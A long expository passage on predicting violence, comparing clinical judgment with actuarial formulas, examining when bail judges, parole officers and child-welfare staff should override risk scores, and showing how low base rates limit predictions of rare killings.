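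Violence is a harder case for this argument than student grades, because it is less obvious whether each factor should raise or lower the score. Few people would guess that an offender should score lower for killing a victim than for barely hurting one, as happens on the VRAG. An expert relying on intuition would get the direction of that item wrong, and equal weighting would not correct the mistake. Equal weights are a good fallback when data are scarce, but someone still has to check the direction of each item against outcomes.

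### Vivid facts and neglected base rates

Clinicians can give too much weight to facts that are hard to ignore, such as a patient's agitation, and overlook less noticeable ones, such as age. Werner, Rose and colleagues (1984), in *Psychiatrists' judgments of dangerousness in patients on an acute care unit*, found that psychiatrists relied on hostility, agitation, suspiciousness and previous assaults when predicting violence on the ward, but the patients who were actually assaultive had a different profile.

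Judges appear to make a similar mistake with the current charge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in Kleinberg's data, judges were most likely to release high-risk defendants when the charge was minor, and treated low-risk defendants as dangerous when it was serious. Judges may also use much less information than they believe. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a rule that used only two facts best described how about three-quarters of the participants made bail decisions. Such a rule can be enough if it uses the right facts, but people can easily rely on a vivid fact instead of a useful one.

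More information can make the facts harder to weigh. Karelaia and Hogarth found that G averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three facts and 0.71 in tasks with more, and a prison file contains far more than three.

Neglecting base rates causes a different kind of error, which the lens model misses because it measures accuracy with a correlation. A correlation, like the AUC, stays the same if a psychologist raises every estimate by 20 percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments in which professional judges neglected base rates, as Lin and colleagues' volunteers did.

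A formula gets its base rate from the cases used to build it. When the evidence is weak, the formula's predictions stay close to that rate. A psychologist who has just heard a frightening threat may give an estimate much further from the base rate than the threat justifies. The formula has this advantage only where its base rate is roughly right, as the VRAG's inflated percentages in Zurich showed.

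### Why experience teaches so little

Lin and colleagues point out that whether clinicians learn to correct these errors with experience depends on the setting. In a "kind" learning environment, people get prompt and accurate feedback on their predictions, but most of the justice system is a "wicked" one, where feedback comes late or never. A psychologist who advises against parole may never learn whether the prisoner would have hurt anyone. If he is released, he may attack someone in another city three years later without her hearing of it.

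Even when a psychologist knows the outcome, it reveals little about whether a single prediction was accurate. If a man given a 30% risk of violence commits none for two years, the estimate may have been exactly right. To find out, the psychologist would have to compare many such men, as the developers of a formula do. The VRAG's developers could examine 618 outcomes together without relying on memory.

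Predictions can also help cause the outcomes that seem to confirm them. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects a table to tip badly, serves it carelessly and gets a poor tip. A ward nurse who expects a patient to be aggressive might handle him more roughly and provoke him. Dawes suggests that clinicians write down their predictions and check all of them later, because people tend to remember their successes, especially cases where they were right and a formula was wrong.

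Prompt feedback might not be enough, though. In the tasks where Karelaia and Hogarth could compare early and late performance, accuracy rose by 0.18 on average over about 100 practice judgments. They found no evidence that telling people the outcomes contributed to this. Telling people how strongly each fact was related to the outcome did help them weight the facts better. This result is tentative, because only ten of the tasks they compared gave people no feedback.

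This doesn't conflict with the benefit of feedback in Lin and colleagues' experiment, because those volunteers mostly learned to lower their estimates, which doesn't necessarily improve a correlation. A psychologist who wants to learn which facts predict violence would probably do better to study a table of results from thousands of cases, which is close to using a formula.

### Do the tasks favour formulas?

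Defenders of clinical judgment sometimes reply that linear formulas predict better because researchers choose tasks that suit such formulas. If danger depends on how facts interact, a formula that only adds points should miss it.

Two of the tasks in Dawes's table were meant to involve interactions between variables. Meehl chose the diagnosis of psychosis because clinicians believed that it depended on the pattern of MMPI scores, but the formulas still predicted it better than the clinicians did. In the ellipse experiment, the correct answer was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for an ellipse's size, shape and greyness. Although every term is a product, the sum of the three values had a correlation of 0.97 with the correct answer. Addition works here because raising any one of the values always raises the answer.

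Adding fixed points for each fact fails when the same fact raises the risk for some people and lowers it for others. Living with a partner might lower the risk for a man who fights in bars and raise it for a man who beats his partners, so no fixed number of points can be right for both. But a formula doesn't have to be linear. A decision tree could first separate people by whether they have a history of domestic violence, then count living with a partner differently for each group. The evidence that more flexible methods predict crime better than simple ones is mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that this is because risk tools use few facts, with few complicated patterns among them. If so, a clinician who hopes to predict better than the formula has more to gain from finding facts it leaves out than from finding patterns in the facts it uses.

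Critics also say that the studies used the wrong experts or the wrong outcomes. Dawes replied that critics had been given 25 years to find better experts and had not produced any. The strongest counterexample he knew of was a study by Libby, in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which companies would go bankrupt, and 77% of them did better than models of their own judgments. Goldberg then put the financial figures on a more suitable scale, and 72% of the models did better than the officers. Goldberg's result supports the models, but it also shows that their success can depend on how a researcher codes the facts.

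A formula's advantage also depends on the outcome being predicted. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, confirmed that models of judges generally predict better than the judges themselves, and found that the advantage was larger when the outcome was objective than when it was a subjective rating or a test score. A formula may therefore improve less on a clinician's prediction of how well a patient will settle into a hostel than on a prediction of assaults. Whether a man attacked someone is an objective matter, even if the records are incomplete, so this finding favours the formula for predicting violence.

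The critics have a stronger case about information. In most lens model tasks, the experimenter chose and supplied the facts, so judges had little chance to discover anything new. When judges had to find or assess the facts themselves, the models' average advantage fell from 0.10 to 0.05. The 2025 meta-analysis by Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues shows that tools also beat unaided judgment in direct comparisons about offending. But most of the research on why formulas predict better has left out interviews, where clinicians claim to learn most.

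Averages can also hide valuable knowledge if it applies to very few people. A psychologist who spots a single broken-leg case among 200 prisoners will predict that man's behaviour better than the formula does, but one correct prediction will barely change her C.

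## When a person should overrule the formula

Recognising a broken-leg case is the hard part. Some researchers have checked what happens when judges, parole officers and social workers overrule a formula.

### Meehl's broken leg

Meehl used the broken-leg example in his 1954 book and returned to it in a 1957 essay, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* A sociologist's equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the sociologist learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would lower the estimate. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none turned up in the sociologist's sample.

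Meehl gave several reasons for trusting the professor's broken leg over the equation's prediction that he would go to the cinema. A doctor can establish that the leg is broken. Everyone agrees that a broken leg keeps people at home, and a huge number of past cases support this. It keeps them at home regardless of their other traits, even if they love films. And predicting that the professor will stay in doesn't depend on any disputed theory of his personality.

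The stroke that left the prisoner unable to walk or use his right arm meets all of these conditions. The psychologist also inferred from the prisoner's flush of anger that he was planning an attack. That inference fails every condition, because a different interviewer might not have noticed the flush, nobody has counted how often men who flush go on to attack someone, and the inference relies on a theory about how the prisoner hides his feelings.

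Meehl advised overruling the formula when the situation is "as clear as a broken leg; otherwise, very, very seldom". He thought people see such clear exceptions where there are none. In a 1989 article, he, Dawes and Faust concluded that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many, and overrule the formula more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

Some apparent broken legs are facts the formula has already counted. The clerk's scoring sheet gives the prisoner a point for his threat to the cellmate. If the parole board then raises the resulting 30% because of the threat, it counts the threat twice. The VRAG has no item for threats, but its score may already partly reflect them, because men who make threats may also tend to drink heavily or have a personality disorder, both of which it scores. The board needs to know how much more common threats are among violent men than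 among nonviolent men *with the same score*. A comparison among prisoners in general will usually make the threat look more informative than it is.

### What an override has to achieve

Suppose a formula predicts whether each of 1,000 people will be violent, and is right about 700 of them. Someone then picks 100 of these people at random and reverses the formula's predictions for them. On average, this corrects 30 wrong predictions and makes 70 right ones wrong, so the number of correct predictions falls from 700 to 660.

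More generally, if the formula was wrong in a share *q* of the *n* cases reversed, the number of correct answers changes by *qn* − (1 − *q*)*n*, or *n*(2*q* − 1). This is positive only if *q* is more than half. So if both kinds of error are equally bad, a person improves on the formula only by reversing it in cases where it is wrong more often than right. To do that, the person has to know which cases the formula is likely to get wrong, not just that it makes many mistakes.

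This test is harder to pass when the formula is more accurate. The next table shows how strong the reason for an override must be, as a likelihood ratio, which here means how many times more common the reason is in cases the formula gets wrong than in cases it gets right.

| Formula's accuracy | Likelihood ratio needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 70% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |

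A real broken leg passes this test easily. Suppose that, among men with the prisoner's score, strokes as severe as his are 50 times less common in those who go on to attack someone than in those who don't. His odds of violence would then fall from 30:70 to 0.6:70, which lowers his risk from 30% to under 1%. Few impressions from an interview can change the odds nearly that much.

The two errors are seldom equally bad, however. Suppose a parole board thinks that releasing a man who then attacks someone is four times as bad as holding a harmless man. It should hold anyone with a risk above 20%, because at 20% the expected harms are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). Overruling the formula to hold men is then worthwhile if more than one in five of them would have attacked someone, and overruling it to release men is worthwhile only if more than four in five of them are harmless.

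The greater harm of an attack usually doesn't justify overriding the formula in the cautious direction. If the designers set the cut-off at 20% to allow for that harm, the board would count it twice by citing it again as a reason to hold a man whose risk is 10%. To justify holding him, the board needs new evidence about him with a likelihood ratio above 2.25, which would raise his risk above 20%.

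### Why the right answers are hard to see

To apply this test to real overrides, a researcher has to know how often the formula was wrong when someone overruled it. Selective labels make this hard to measure, because nobody learns what a detained man would have done if released.

Looking only at the people judges released doesn't solve the problem. A judge might release a man with a high score because his family came to court and promised to watch him. If he stays out of trouble, that is poor evidence about men with the same score whose families stayed away. Making extreme assumptions about the detained people doesn't help much either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) calculated what share of judges in one American city did worse than an algorithm if all the detained defendants would have offended, and if none would have. The two assumptions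 gave a range of 0% to 98%.

Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, which has given researchers better ways around the problem. Lenient and strict judges in these courts see similar defendants, but the lenient ones release more of them, so more of the outcomes are known.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used this in their study of bail in New York City, which became the best-known case for algorithms in pretrial decisions. They began with the defendants whom lenient judges had released. An algorithm then chose the riskiest of them to detain, until the share still released matched that of a stricter judge. Because all of these defendants had actually been released, the researchers knew how those the algorithm would release had behaved, and could compare them with the people the stricter judge released.

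In their simulations, following the algorithm could have cut crime (again, mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The study compared the algorithm with judges who didn't have it, so it couldn't show whether judges who see a score and sometimes reject it do better than the score alone.

### Sixty-two bail judges

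Angelova and colleagues asked that question in a large mid-Atlantic city whose judges had used a risk tool for years. They studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 on the risk of a new arrest. The law allowed the judges to consider only these two risks.

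The judges overrode the tool in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

A judge might override the tool simply because she wants to release more people than its designers did, which reflects her values rather than her skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the tool had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

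That estimate had to include people whom judges had detained. For each cut-off on the tool's scale, the researchers plotted every judge's release rate for defendants below it against the misconduct rate of those she released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. If a judge releases almost everyone below a cut-off, the misconduct rate of those she releases is close to that of the whole group. Since the judges saw similar defendants, the result applies to all the judges' defendants.

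The judges' decisions led to more misconduct than following the tool would have, by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and that 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only arrests for violent crimes.

The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. This is the study's most hopeful result but one of its less certain, because 10% of 62 is about six judges and the margin of error allows a true share near zero or above 20%. When the researchers replaced the city's simple points system with a machine learning model, the share of judges who did better fell to 5%. The evidence that judges differ in skill is firmer. A judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second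 half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise.

The study was also a poor test of what a judge can learn by meeting someone. The judges usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail, typically for less than five minutes, compared with the hour a psychologist might spend with a prisoner, and the judge rarely asked him anything. The judges had some information that the tool lacked, such as details of the charge, whether the defendant had a telephone, and whether an officer thought he was a threat to a witness.

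### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups to compare good and bad overriding. The better group included every judge with at least a one in ten chance of being better than the tool, so it may include some who weren't. The misconduct rate among defendants was 1.5 percentage points below the tool's for the better group and 3.5 points above it for the other judges.

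The better judges did not override the formula less often than the others. The researchers found no clear link between performance and experience, sex, race, political party or having a law degree. Police work was the only background that mattered, and former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The two groups also used the tool's inputs, such as age and previous arrests, in almost the same way. The researchers used these inputs to model each group's decisions. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their decisions, as most of Goldberg's psychologists had, while the better judges did better than theirs. In lens model terms, the better judges had a positive *C*.

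Part of the difference was in which extra facts they used. The weaker judges were harder on defendants who lived in another state or had no telephone number, though neither fact helped much in judging risk. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult or flagged by court staff for an aggravating factor, though these facts did predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

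The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. Sometimes a judge hears the case of a person arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else. A judge can learn almost nothing about the next defendant from such a case, and usually a different judge had released the person. But over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

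The groups also set different conditions for release. The weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to require money bail. The better judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with the victim. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the better judges understood defendants' needs. These conditions may also prevent misconduct, so some of the better judges' apparent skill at prediction could be skill at managing risk. A court would value that just as much, but it wouldn't show that the judges could tell who was dangerous.

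### A trial in which the judge did better

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), seems to support the opposite conclusion. For each case in Dane County, Wisconsin, the researchers randomly decided whether the judge would see the results of the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor pretrial tool. A fixed formula turned the scores into a recommendation either to release the person on a promise to return or to require cash bail. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases.

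Random assignment is another way to deal with selective labels. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and the same number in each would behave well if released without bail. If the judge releases 600 of these well-behaved people without the tool and 620 with it, 20 more people avoid unnecessary bail because of the tool. The total number who would behave well cancels out when the groups are compared, so the researchers could measure how much the tool changed each kind of error without knowing that total. They could not measure the judge's overall error rate.

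The tool had little effect. The judge's decisions differed from the tool's recommendation in 30% of cases without the tool and in about 25% with it. The judge's error rate did not clearly change for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions alone. No court did this, so they could only calculate a range of possible results, but the range was narrow enough to show that the tool would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. Its overall error rate for violent crime would also have been higher. They did the same with Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, giving it the facts that the Public Safety Assessment uses and asking for a decision. It too was harsher than the judge and required unnecessary bail more often. Neither the tool nor the language model was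 clearly better than the judge at identifying people who would miss court or commit crimes.

### How both results can be true

The two studies agree more than their main findings suggest. The Wisconsin trial found that showing judges a score changed few decisions and improved none of the measured error rates. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city already had a score, followed it most of the time, and mostly did worse when they overrode it. Both results are consistent with advice having little influence on the cases that matter. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

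The studies' findings conflict mainly on whether the tool alone would do better than a judge, but the studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues set the tool to release exactly as many people as each judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the tool's recommendations unchanged, and these were much stricter than the judge's decisions. The tool recommended cash bail for 36% of people, while the judge required it for about 25%.

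That difference alone would produce many extra errors. Only about 5% of the people in the trial were arrested for a violent crime. If 5 in 100 people would commit one, a rule that requires bail from 36 of the 100 must do so unnecessarily for at least 31, counting only violence. A judge who requires bail from 25 could do so unnecessarily for as few as 20. A tool could therefore rank people better than the judge and still make more mistakes because someone set its cut-off too low. The Wisconsin result is good evidence against letting that tool decide with that cut-off, but weak evidence that the judge was better at telling dangerous people from harmless ones.

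Ben-Michael and colleagues partly address this by varying how bad each error is assumed to be. For violent crime, they found that the judge's decisions were clearly preferable if an unnecessary bail order is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. For missed court dates, an unnecessary bail order would have to be at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then misses court. Below these values, the data didn't show whether the judge's decisions were better. Many people would consider a violent crime more than three times as bad as an unnecessary bail order, and for them the trial is inconclusive.

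Another difference is that the mid-Atlantic city had developed its tool on local defendants and updated it several times, while the Wisconsin court used a national one. The people deciding cases in Dane County may also have resembled the better-performing tenth of judges in the other study, which neither study rules out.

The broader evidence on human and machine teams is discouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that people working with an AI system did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. We would expect this if people accept some good advice and reject some of it for bad reasons.

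### Parole, probation and child welfare

Parole officers in Georgia use a score from 1 to 10 to decide how closely to supervise someone, but they can overrule it. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, looked at 8,352 parolees whose scores were close to a boundary between supervision levels. Officers chose closer supervision than the score called for in 15% of cases and lighter supervision in 11%. Within three years, police had arrested 55% of the people given closer supervision, 63% of those given lighter supervision and 62% of those whose officers followed the score.

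The people the officers worried about most were arrested least. The officers may have chosen badly, but closer supervision may also have prevented some crimes. Assamidanov and Powell tried to separate these effects by comparing officers to whom parolees had been randomly assigned. They concluded that closer supervision reduced arrests and that lighter supervision had no significant effect.

This supports the officers' decisions without showing that they predicted well. If closer supervision helps most people near the boundary, officers would get the same result by choosing parolees at random. The officers may also have been considering how serious a new crime would be. The people they supervised more closely had more previous arrests for violence than those whose officers followed the score (an average of 1.32 against 0.92), but fewer for drugs. An officer might reasonably watch someone with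 more arrests for violence more closely, even if that person is less likely to be arrested for any offense, and a study that counts arrests of every kind cannot test that judgment.

*Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) found that American federal probation officers also used overrides almost entirely to raise people's risk levels, and that sex offenders were especially likely to have their level overridden. People whose level went up were later rearrested at rates closer to those of their original level than their new one, so the overrides made the tool less accurate at predicting rearrest. Some overrides were probably precautions against a rare but very serious crime, but in those cases calling the person "high risk" hides the reason.

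The best example of people correctly distrusting a score comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse see a score that estimates how likely the child is to be removed from home later. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

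These workers had other information about each family, so they could notice when a score was far too low or too high. Noticing such an error is easier than improving on a correctly calculated score. The study is a good reason to keep a person in the process who can spot a malfunction, but it gives much less support for adjusting a working formula because a case feels different.

### Final ratings and summed scores

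Structured professional judgment leaves the final risk level to the assessor's discretion so that one decisive factor can outweigh a low total score. Researchers can test whether this discretion helps by checking whether the final rating predicts violence better than the total score alone.

Some results favour the assessors. Douglas, Ogloff and Hart (2003) studied 100 patients found not guilty by reason of insanity and later released from hospital. Assessors' final HCR-20 ratings of low, moderate or high risk predicted violence in the community, and adding them to the item scores improved the prediction. This suggests that assessors used their discretion well in this sample. But the sample was small, and the final rating and the total score draw on the same items, so it is hard to measure how much one adds to the other.

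The evidence on changing an actuarial result is less favourable. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon's 2009 meta-analysis on sexual offending included three studies in which assessors could adjust the instrument's result, and in all three the adjustments made the predictions less accurate. In Guy's meta-analysis, structured judgment and actuarial tools performed about equally well, which suggests that discretion usually makes little difference.

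Comparing final ratings with sums is a little unfair to the assessors. The HCR-20's total can take about 40 values, while the final rating usually has three levels. Many violent and nonviolent patients therefore receive the same rating, and these ties tend to lower the rating's AUC. An assessor who rated risk from 0 to 100 might achieve a higher AUC without knowing any more about the patients. Assessors may also base their ratings on the assumption that the hospital will carry out the management plan, which is not part of the sum.

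A final rating is easier to defend when the assessor has to explain any large departure from the total score. If a patient has few risk factors but has bought a weapon and named a victim, the explanation is simple and anyone can check it. An assessor who can point only to an overall impression has no reason to expect the override to be more accurate than overrides usually are.

### Earning the right to override

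Some people do seem to override the formula well, but Grove and Meehl argue that a clinician with no record of her own predictions has little reason to think that the average results don't apply to her. They imagine 20 studies, each testing five clinicians, in which only one or two of the 100 beat the formula. They suggest having a clerk count the clinician's hits and misses over a few hundred cases.

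This is good advice, but the counting is harder for decisions about detention than for most clinical predictions. When a judge detains someone the formula would release, she never learns how that person would have behaved if released. She can check her lenient overrides, but most people she releases might have behaved well whichever ones she chose. If 70% of people with the highest score would behave well, more than 70% of those she releases from that group must do so to show that she chose better than chance.

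It also takes many cases to tell skill from luck. If a judge with no special insight released 100 such people, about 61 to 79 of them might behave well. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, a typical judge would need almost 1,200 cases to make 100 lenient overrides, and the average judge there heard about 600 in three and a half years. The researchers could estimate what share of the judges were skilled, but they say the figures for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify which ones.

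A court therefore usually can't decide whom to trust with overrides, but it can limit the reasons it accepts. It could require the judge to write down a specific fact, confirm that the tool doesn't already count it, and explain why it changes the risk enough to justify an override. The court could then find out, across many judges, which reasons predict better than the score. A reason that keeps proving right and comes up often enough can be added to the formula.

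## Predicting rare violence

Most studies of overrides counted missed court dates or new arrests, which are fairly common. The public usually worries more about killings, especially of strangers. Killings are so rare that almost everyone flagged by a method of ordinary accuracy will be a false alarm.

### How the base rate limits a prediction

Suppose an instrument labels 70% of the people who will be violent as high risk (its sensitivity) and leaves 70% of the others unlabelled (its specificity). A yes-or-no label with these figures has an AUC of 0.7, which is typical of violence instruments. But a court needs to know how likely a labelled person is to be violent, which also depends on the base rate.

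Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. The share of the whole group who have the label and will be violent is *sb*. The share who have the label but won't be violent is (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*). Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value (PPV) by dividing the first share by the sum of the two:

PPV = *sb* / [*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)]

The next table applies the instrument to a million people at three base rates.

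| Base rate | Violent people labelled | Harmless people labelled | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 210,000 | 210,000 | 50% |
| 5% | 35,000 | 285,000 | 11% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 70 | 299,970 | about 1 in 4,300 |

The instrument separates violent from harmless people equally well in all three rows. Its label has a likelihood ratio of 2.3 (70% divided by 30%), so it always multiplies the odds of violence by 2.3. Odds of 1 to 9,999 become about 1 to 4,300, which is still tiny.

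In the classic account of this problem, *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a test is useful only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate would alone. The instrument in the table never meets this standard. It is correct for 70% of people at every base rate, but predicting that nobody will be violent is correct for 70% in the first row, 95% in the second and 99.99% in the third. Meehl and Rosen complained that psychologists could hardly ever check their tests in this way, because base rates were "virtually never reported". They also noticed that their colleagues treated the share of patients with a disorder who show a sign as if it were the share of people with the sign who have the disorder, a mistake that *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* describes.

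Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, had already made the point about suicide and noted that it applied to any infrequent event. Health services have accepted it more fully for suicide than for violence. Silva notes that English secure hospitals must use the HCR-20, whereas under official British guidance on self-harm, clinicians should not use risk tools to predict suicide.

Meehl later applied the argument to detention, with a lawyer and a psychiatrist, in *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment* (Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl, 1968). They imagined a test that was 95% accurate for both killers and non-killers, far better than any real one. If one person in 1,000 will kill, testing 100,000 people would correctly identify 95 of the 100 killers, but it would also wrongly identify 4,995 of the 99,900 people who would never kill. A state that detained everyone who tested positive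 would hold about 53 harmless people for each killer.

They then considered a narrower policy of detaining everyone with paranoia. Even if such people were five times as likely to kill as anyone else, the state would detain 199 harmless people for each killer. Giving the imaginary test only to people with paranoia would reduce the number of harmless people detained for each killer to about ten.

### What real instruments achieve

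Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, checked how often predictions came true in 73 samples with almost 25,000 people. For most samples, they had to ask the original researchers how many predictions were correct and how many were incorrect. They counted a rating of moderate or high risk as a prediction that the person would offend.

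| Type of instrument | Median base rate | Median PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 32% | 41% |
| Sexual offending | 17% | 23% |
| Any offending | 28% | 52% |

A moderate or high rating on a violence instrument raised the estimated probability that a person would become violent from about 32% to about 41%. The increase was small because the rating was so common. Of the people who became violent, 92% had received it, but so had 64% of those who did not. Counting only high ratings as predictions of violence would have produced fewer false positives but missed more of the people who became violent.

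A low rating was more informative. Of the people rated low risk, 91% committed no violent offence, compared with about 68% of everyone in a typical sample. Fazel and colleagues estimate that a hospital could discharge ten people rated low risk before one became violent, but only about two if it chose people without an instrument. They suggest using the instruments mainly to screen out people who are unlikely to be violent, and conclude that the evidence does not support basing detention, sentencing or release on the instruments alone.

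Fazel and colleagues also calculate that a state would need to detain a median of two people to prevent one violent offence. The studies followed people for about four years on average, so preventing one offence might mean detaining two people for that long. The figure also depends on a base rate of violence of about one in three. Fazel and colleagues expect the instruments to do worse where violence is less common, such as in general psychiatric clinics.

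A high success rate among people rated low risk also means little when the outcome is rare. If one patient in 10,000 will kill, a psychiatrist who tossed a coin to decide which patients to call safe would be right about 99.99% of them.

### Killings of strangers by people with psychosis

*Schizophrenia and Violence*, a meta-analysis, pooled five studies of homicide and reported that 0.3% of people with schizophrenia or another psychosis had committed homicide, compared with 0.02% of the general population. This 15-fold difference makes such a diagnosis a strong risk factor by the standards of this field, but 997 in 1,000 people with the diagnosis had not killed anyone.

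*Systematic review of stranger homicides by psychotic individuals* (Räsänen, Ojansuu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering 1,438 homicide offenders with psychosis and found that most had killed someone they knew, while about 13% had killed a stranger. In Finland, people with psychosis commit 0.022 stranger homicides per 100,000 inhabitants a year, or about one a year for every 4.5 million people.

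Räsänen and colleagues estimate that between 2.6% and 4.2% of people have a psychotic disorder at some point in their lives. If roughly the same share of Finns have one now, these figures imply that about one in 120,000 to one in 190,000 people with a psychotic disorder kills a stranger in a given year. An instrument with 70% sensitivity and specificity would label between 50,000 and 80,000 patients as dangerous for each such killer it identified, and the state would have to detain all of them for a year to prevent one death.

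The best-known estimate of this kind is from Matthew Large and four colleagues, who concluded in *The predictive value of risk categorization in schizophrenia* (2011) that about 35,000 high-risk patients would have to be detained to prevent one killing of a stranger. The Finnish figures would give a similar number for an instrument with a likelihood ratio of about four, which is better than most. No country could detain even a tenth as many people for this purpose, so the exact number hardly matters.

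An instrument can also identify only people who come to a clinic. In a Chinese study that Räsänen and colleagues include, only about 40% of 107 offenders with schizophrenia had ever been treated for psychosis. In an Australian study, 83% of 169 offenders had previously been in contact with mental health services. Where treatment is scarce, even a perfect instrument used by every psychiatrist would therefore miss most of these killings.

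### Clinicians face the same arithmetic

Such numbers aren't a reason to prefer clinical judgment to instruments, though psychiatrists sometimes cite them as one. A psychiatrist's opinion also has a sensitivity and a specificity, so Bayes' rule applies to it too, and the base rate limits it in the same way.

In Whiting and colleagues' English study, clinicians' risk notes had a likelihood ratio of 3.5, better than the 2.3 of the instrument in the first table. If clinicians' opinions were equally informative about an act that one patient in 10,000 commits, a patient who worried them would have a risk of about 1 in 2,900. A clinician who feels sure that such a patient will commit the act is probably making the same mistake as the volunteers who overestimated uncommon risks.

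A psychiatrist who predicted a killing only in the most alarming cases would wrongly accuse fewer people but miss more killers. Suppose she identifies only 20% of future killers and wrongly accuses only one harmless person in 1,000. Her likelihood ratio is 200, which is high, but at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about 2% of the people she names would go on to kill. The same trade-off applies to an instrument with a very high cut-off.

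### When specific evidence changes the odds

The best reply to this arithmetic is that nobody assesses the whole population. The police usually assess a man because he has done something alarming. If he has named a victim, written out a plan and bought a gun, it seems absurd to judge him by the base rate for all men.

The reply is correct in principle, because strong enough evidence can overcome any base rate. The next table shows how strong that evidence must be, measured as a likelihood ratio.

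| Base rate | Ratio needed for a 10% risk | Ratio needed for a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 | 19 |
| 1% | 11 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 111 | 999 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,111 | 9,999 |

If 1 person in 10,000 will commit an attack, evidence must be 9,999 times as common among attackers as among harmless people to raise the probability of an attack to 50%. Even if every attacker showed this evidence, at most one in 9,999 harmless people could show it.

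Most known risk factors are much too common to predict rare violence. *Homicide by men diagnosed with schizophrenia* compared 160 male patients who had killed with similar patients who had not. The killers were more likely to have a history of violence or drug misuse, to have stopped taking their medication as prescribed, and to have missed their last appointment. But if even 5% of harmless patients miss an appointment, the likelihood ratio for missing one is at most 20.

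Several pieces of evidence together could raise the estimated risk much more than one alone. Suppose a named victim, a written plan and a recently bought gun are each 20 times more common among attackers than among harmless people. Multiplying the three ratios gives 8,000, which would raise a risk of 1 in 10,000 to 44%. But this multiplication is valid only if the three facts are independent both among attackers and among harmless people. They probably aren't, since a man who writes out a revenge fantasy will usually name someone in it, whether or not he means to act. If the combined ratio is 500, the risk is about 5%. That is nearly 500 times the ordinary risk and a good reason to investigate, but about 19 out of 20 people with the same evidence against them would be harmless.

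Referral helps because it raises the base rate. If one in 100 people referred to a police unit would otherwise attack someone, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 raises the chance to even. A company that screens all its chatbot users would start from a much lower base rate. But if people are referred to the unit because they made threats, the one-in-100 figure already reflects those threats, so only further evidence, such as the gun, should raise it.

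Some evidence is strong enough on its own to show that a person is dangerous. If the police stop a man outside his former workplace with a loaded rifle and a list of colleagues' names, they don't need a study to know that he is dangerous. The case resembles Meehl's broken leg, because almost nobody does this without meaning harm. However, such evidence tends to appear late, and many assessments have to begin with only an angry message.

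### How threat assessment works

Threat assessment is a way of deciding whether a particular person is moving towards an attack. The police and intelligence services use it for people who might commit terrorism or other mass attacks. Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, contrast it with the risk assessment of prisoners, which helps decide when and under what conditions to release someone. Threat assessors have to judge a person of concern before he starts to plan or carry out an attack.

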